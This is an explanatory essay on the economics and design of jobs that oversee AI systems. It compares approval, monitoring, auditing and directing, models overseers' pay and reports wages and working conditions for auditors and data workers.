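Two hypothetical insurers use the same AI system. Each settles 10,000 claims a year and makes exactly the same errors. The first spends $30,000 a year on an approver who has never refused a claim, and the second has no approver. What does the first insurer get for that money?

The firm may be paying for protection against something that has not happened yet. Perhaps the approver would refuse an absurd payment if she saw one, in which case she has some control even though the two firms' records are identical. Suppose such a payment comes up once in a million claims, so that the firm has a 1 percent chance of facing one each year. If she would certainly stop it, she is worth her cost when the payment would lose the firm at least $3 million. If she would stop it only 13.6 percent of the time, the rate at which paid testers blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's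 experiment, the loss would have to be at least about $22 million. The firm can find out which rate is closer to the truth by planting a few absurd claims.

If she approves those too, her work is still useful to the firm. It may satisfy a law, though this defeats the law's purpose if lawmakers wanted safety. It may reassure customers who believe that somebody checks their claims, but only while they don't know the truth. It may also give the firm someone to dismiss after a scandal, which is Elish's crumple zone.

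Holding an approver accountable cannot improve her decisions if she has no power to make different ones. If the risk of blame deterred everyone from taking the job, the firm would have to improve the system or give the approver real authority, but firms can usually find somebody who needs the work. Punishing her may even make things worse if it satisfies the public while the managers who chose the system keep their jobs.

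Being answerable for a decision is different from taking the blame for it. A customer whose insurance claim was refused may value having a named person who must find out what happened and explain it. That person needs access to the facts but no power over the original decision. Some people would pay for this service, but the firm should call it customer service rather than control.

### Which kinds of oversight pass

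Judging by these cases, the four kinds of oversight tend to fail different tests.

| Kind | Tests it tends to pass | Tests it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | Authority over the single output | Time, independent information, accuracy |
| Monitoring | Authority to stop the system | Accuracy, when problems are rare |
| Auditing | Time, independent information | Authority to stop the system |
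| Directing | Time, authority | Information about what the system went on to do |

Approval gives people the least control when decisions are many and small. It can work when they are few and important and the approver has her own evidence, as when two doctors independently review each of an AI's first hundred prescriptions. Auditors can more easily find out the truth, but they often cannot act on it. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism, but they cannot halt a model, and the companies can limit what evaluators see or disclose.

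Directing most often qualifies as real control, and the Cigna case shows why. In 2014, company officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. They estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The company acknowledged in a presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but the officials went ahead. They had time, information and the authority to decide either way, and their decision probably changed more outcomes than any doctor's signature did. It is less clear whether they had fitting intentions, because patients and the company might disagree about what the list was for.

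Much directing involves far less control than this. A manager who never looks at what her AI agent does could regain much of her control by having an auditor check a sample of its work each month and changing the agent's limits when the sample looks bad.

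## Pay and working conditions in oversight jobs

A checker's pay depends on what her checks are worth to the employer and on how many other people could make them. In the first insurance example, each check saves the insurer $8 and takes six minutes, so an hour of checking is worth $80, and the insurer will not pay more than that. If thousands of people could do the job equally well, the insurer can hire one of them for about the $30 an hour they would earn elsewhere. If she is the only person who can do the job, she may get close to $80.

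This upper limit on pay falls as the AI makes fewer errors and rises as each error costs more. Being the last person a process needs therefore makes a worker well paid only if errors are costly and few others could replace her.

### The case for high pay

When machines can do a task cheaply, competition pushes the task's price towards the cost of the computing, however much training people once needed to do it. Catalini and colleagues expect income to move to people who can judge the machine's work and take responsibility for it. They think the best-paid experts may gather in a few firms with enough capital to guarantee what AI produces.

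The need for capital weakens the case for high wages. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year cannot cover the loss if a $20 million bridge fails, but a large firm can. Part of the price of a guarantee therefore goes to whoever supplies the capital. The engineer's share depends on how much her judgement reduces the firm's losses, and an approver employed mainly to take the blame reduces them very little.

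Catalini and colleagues also call the pay premium for scarce skills "precarious". If somebody finds a way to measure what an expert judges from experience, machines can take over that work and the expert's pay falls towards the cost of computing. Checking also demands more skill as AI improves, so they expect the high pay to go to a shrinking group of exceptional experts.

Smith makes a similar case for middle managers in Noahpinion. He expects their salaries to rise relative to junior staff's as checking becomes scarcer than the work juniors produce with AI. That could happen without any manager getting a raise, if juniors' pay falls. His prediction depends on good managers staying scarce, but engineers who no longer write code might be able to learn the job.

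### Why pay might stop growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a much less favourable result for the long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include energy production, logistics and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. For this type, he suggests hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

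All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model, even if people start out as the only ones who do it. Suppose that overseeing AI is a bottleneck:

1. More computing power lets machines execute more tasks, but the number of human overseers stays the same.
2. An extra hour of oversight becomes more and more valuable.
3. Replacing that hour takes a fixed amount of computing power.
4. At some point the hour is worth more than the computing power, so firms automate it.

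From then on, a worker's pay cannot exceed

price of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

An invented economy shows what happens next. People supply 100 hours of oversight, and

output in dollars = √(1,000 × execution × oversight).

One unit of computing power does one unit of execution, and it takes ten units of computing power to replace an hour of human oversight. Workers and owners of computing power each earn what they add to output.

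| Units of computing power | Output | Overseers' hourly pay | Overseers' share of income | Hourly pay if only people can oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,000 | $10 | 50% | $10 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50 | 50% | $50 |
| 9,000 | $50,000 | $50 | 10% | $150 |
| 99,000 | $500,000 | $50 | 1% | $497 |

When only 40 units of computing power are available, each unit costs $25. Replacing an hour of human oversight takes ten units, so it would cost $250, while the overseer earns only $10. With 1,000 units available, the price falls to $5 and replacing the hour costs $50, which is what the overseer now earns. After that, an overseer who asked for $51 would lose the job, so hourly pay stays at $50 while output grows fiftyfold. Workers' share of income tends towards zero even though nobody's hourly pay falls.

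People who do supplementary work may keep it indefinitely, but their pay can't rise above the cost of replacing them, because firms would then replace them. A judge who reviews rulings drafted by AI might therefore keep her job without ever sharing in the economy's growth.

The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the brains of eight billion people have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of human brains in roughly 13 to 23 years. This is a very loose guide, because an AI system may need much more or much less computing power than a brain for the same job.

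### Who gains on the way there

Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they stay in the AI economy, their work must be worth at least that much there. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they would have to compete with AI companies for land or energy. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular worker will earn as much as before.

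The last human task can pay very well for a while. Suppose nobody in the invented economy knows how to automate oversight until it has 9,000 units of computing power. Overseers' pay climbs to $150 an hour, then drops to $50 as soon as software can do the work. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this when progress depends on new AI abilities, and more gradual changes when it depends on computing power. His model is therefore compatible with the argument of Catalini and colleagues, because scarce overseers can earn high wages until a machine can do their job.

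Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, sees a resemblance to the model in the pay of construction workers on American data centres, who earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than those on other projects. This is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise their pay even if nobody were trying to automate their work.

### When only a person will do

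The ceiling disappears if only humans can do some bottleneck oversight. In the last column of the table, overseers' pay keeps rising with computing power, and they continue to receive half of all income. A law or customers who insist on a person could create such work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose struggle matters to spectators because they are human. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. This argument is persuasive for a diagnosis but much less so for a hearing, where the person may want a human to decide regardless of accuracy.

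Even so, human-only oversight would not necessarily make overseers rich. Thompson and colleagues point out that an economy can grow without limit even if machines cannot do everything, as long as they can do enough of the work that growth depends on. If firms can expand in fields that need no human overseer, the value of human oversight stays limited. High pay would also attract more people, which would lower wages. With ten times as many hours of oversight available, the wage in the last row of the table would be $157 instead of $497. A rule that let one person sign for a thousand machines would also create very little scarcity of overseers.

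Thompson and colleagues have other objections. Restrepo assumes that doubling both labour and computing power doubles output, which may be wrong if growth also requires scarce minerals. People also change what they buy as they become richer, spending more on things like healthcare and education. A comparison with an economy that has no automation doesn't show that workers would gain from further automation today. If the owners of AI became powerful enough, they might also pay workers less than those workers contribute.

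They also doubt that computing power will keep growing so quickly. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, though these figures are old and do not cover the specialised chips that run AI. In the invented economy, slower growth would delay overseers' replacement but also keep their pay low for longer, because each hour of oversight is worth less when there is less machine work to oversee.

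### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's work is a better guide to pay in the next few years. Their comparison of accounting and inventory clerks shows that pay can rise when machines take over the easy part of a job and fall when they take over the hard part. They also tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in each task's description. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its wages rose by 18 percent.

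The same AI system can have opposite effects on two workers. An agent that writes routine code takes over the easy part of a senior engineer's job, leaving design and difficult problems, but it takes over the hard part of a junior engineer's job, which was writing working code. Autor and Thompson therefore expect seniors' pay to rise and juniors' to fall. They also thought more people might enter programming at the junior level, but the payroll data show young people's employment falling in the occupations most exposed to AI.

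In medicine, AI may mainly change who is allowed to do the checking. If AI can make difficult diagnoses, doctors will have less control over that work and their pay may fall. Nurse practitioners could take on diagnoses with AI's help and earn more, unless doctors' organisations prevent it. A law that lets only doctors approve an AI's diagnosis would protect doctors' pay but deny nurse practitioners that opportunity.

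Oversight seems likely to pay well if the overseer has to design, diagnose or investigate and few people can do the work, and badly if she only compares an output with a list. Difficulty alone is not enough to raise pay. For example, an automatic filter that removes obviously abusive posts leaves moderators with the difficult ones, but a platform that can hire qualified moderators from many countries has little need to pay them more.

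### What similar jobs pay now

No official statistics separate out the pay of people who oversee AI, so the best available comparison is with similar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers American employees in general and insurance claims assessors, and O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* covers auditors. For contract work, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* collects advertised rates from 49 platforms, and the same site's *AI Video Evaluator* is a single advertisement near the bottom of the pay range. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of data workers in Kenya. Much of the contract work is labelling rather than oversight, because the ratings are used only to train a later model.

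| Work | Pay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| American accountants and auditors | $40.23 an hour | Median, 2025 |
| American claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | $37.50 an hour | Median, May 2025 |
| All American employees | $24.51 an hour | Median, May 2025 |
| AI training and evaluation | $50 an hour | Median advertised rate, December 2026 |
| AI video evaluation | $12–15 an hour | One advertisement, December 2026 |
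| Kenyan data workers | About $200 a month | Average earnings from main employer or platform, 57 people |

People with recognised skills in checking are paid fairly well. Auditors earn 64 percent more than the median employee, and the best-paid tenth earn at least $69.27 an hour, although most auditors still check people's work, not machines'. Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that software engineers now mainly check and maintain code written by AI, so a growing part of their salaries may already pay for oversight.

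At the $50 rate for contract work, a contractor would need about 20 paid hours every week of the year to earn as much as the median employee does full time. Pay varies greatly within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance and another advertising $24. Differences between tasks may explain part of this gap. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that specialists in rich countries can earn A$400–800 an hour but that such tasks are rare. Most of the workers it interviewed normally received A$6 a day or less.

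In Kenya, $200 a month is about a dollar an hour for a 45-hour week. Most respondents had a bachelor's degree. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and none of them earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of living and working costs. The sample was small and voluntary, and WageIndicator ran the survey with a workers' association during mass layoffs. More than 1,000 people had just lost their jobs after Meta ended a contract for content moderation and AI training, which probably made respondents more worried about the future.

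The loss of that contract helps explain why necessary work can pay so little. A platform needs moderators, but it can replace any one of them or move the whole operation to another country. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi says her employer repeatedly left her "on the bench" for months without a stable income. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* draws on contact with 116 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes physical and psychological harm and intense pressure to meet targets.

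Workers in rich countries have some of the same problems. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training and unclear performance measures among the complaints of American data workers. The union campaigns for these workers, so it has a reason to emphasise bad experiences. Professional qualifications may raise hourly pay without making it secure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that the people who train AI include laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), Posada, a researcher, argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

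### Making oversight a better job

Psychologists who study work design look at how the content and organisation of work affect workers. Their SMART model describes good work as stimulating, possible to master, autonomous, connected to other people and tolerable in its demands. Faas and colleagues used this model to interpret their workshops, in which twelve people with grading experience checked an AI system's grades.

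Some participants felt useless, bored or tired. One said the layout of the answers brought back old habits of grading exams. Others were unsure what they were responsible for. The significance of the task seemed to affect how participants experienced it. One who wanted to save students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the others, while another felt bad about taking points away from students.

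An employer could add variety by sending overseers the unusual and borderline cases, which participants found more engaging, but a shift of only hard decisions may be exhausting. Combining oversight with other work might be better. The insurer's checker, for example, could settle some claims herself, which would also keep her in practice.

Autonomy is harder to provide in monitoring. A person watching a live system cannot choose when something goes wrong, but she can choose what to inspect and can be given the authority to stop the system. Being free to choose their own method did not satisfy the workshop participants, who did not know where their responsibilities ended. Two groups designed a screen without an "accept" or "reject" decision for each test, to stop themselves from regrading everything. That design would not work where the law requires a person to approve each decision.

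People who monitor machines also get little feedback, because nothing happens when they do well. Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many errors they have found, or how many students passed because of their corrections. The insurer could likewise tell its checker which of her decisions customers later disputed. These figures would make useful work more satisfying, but they would also show when the checks change almost nothing. In that case a better interface will not make the job meaningful, and the employer would have to give the checker more authority or different work.

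These ideas are plausible, but little direct evidence supports them. Faas and colleagues did not test whether their participants' designs would help people catch more errors or stay in the job longer. The participants were between 20 and 32 years old, spent 20 minutes on the checking and drew their designs on paper.

Employers have unequal reasons to improve these jobs. An auditor who dislikes her job can move to another firm, so her employer gains by improving it. A Kenyan data worker with few alternatives has much less bargaining power, so improvements may have to come from organised workers, the companies that buy the work, or the law. The changes so far are modest. WageIndicator reports that the outsourcing company CloudFactory now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects.
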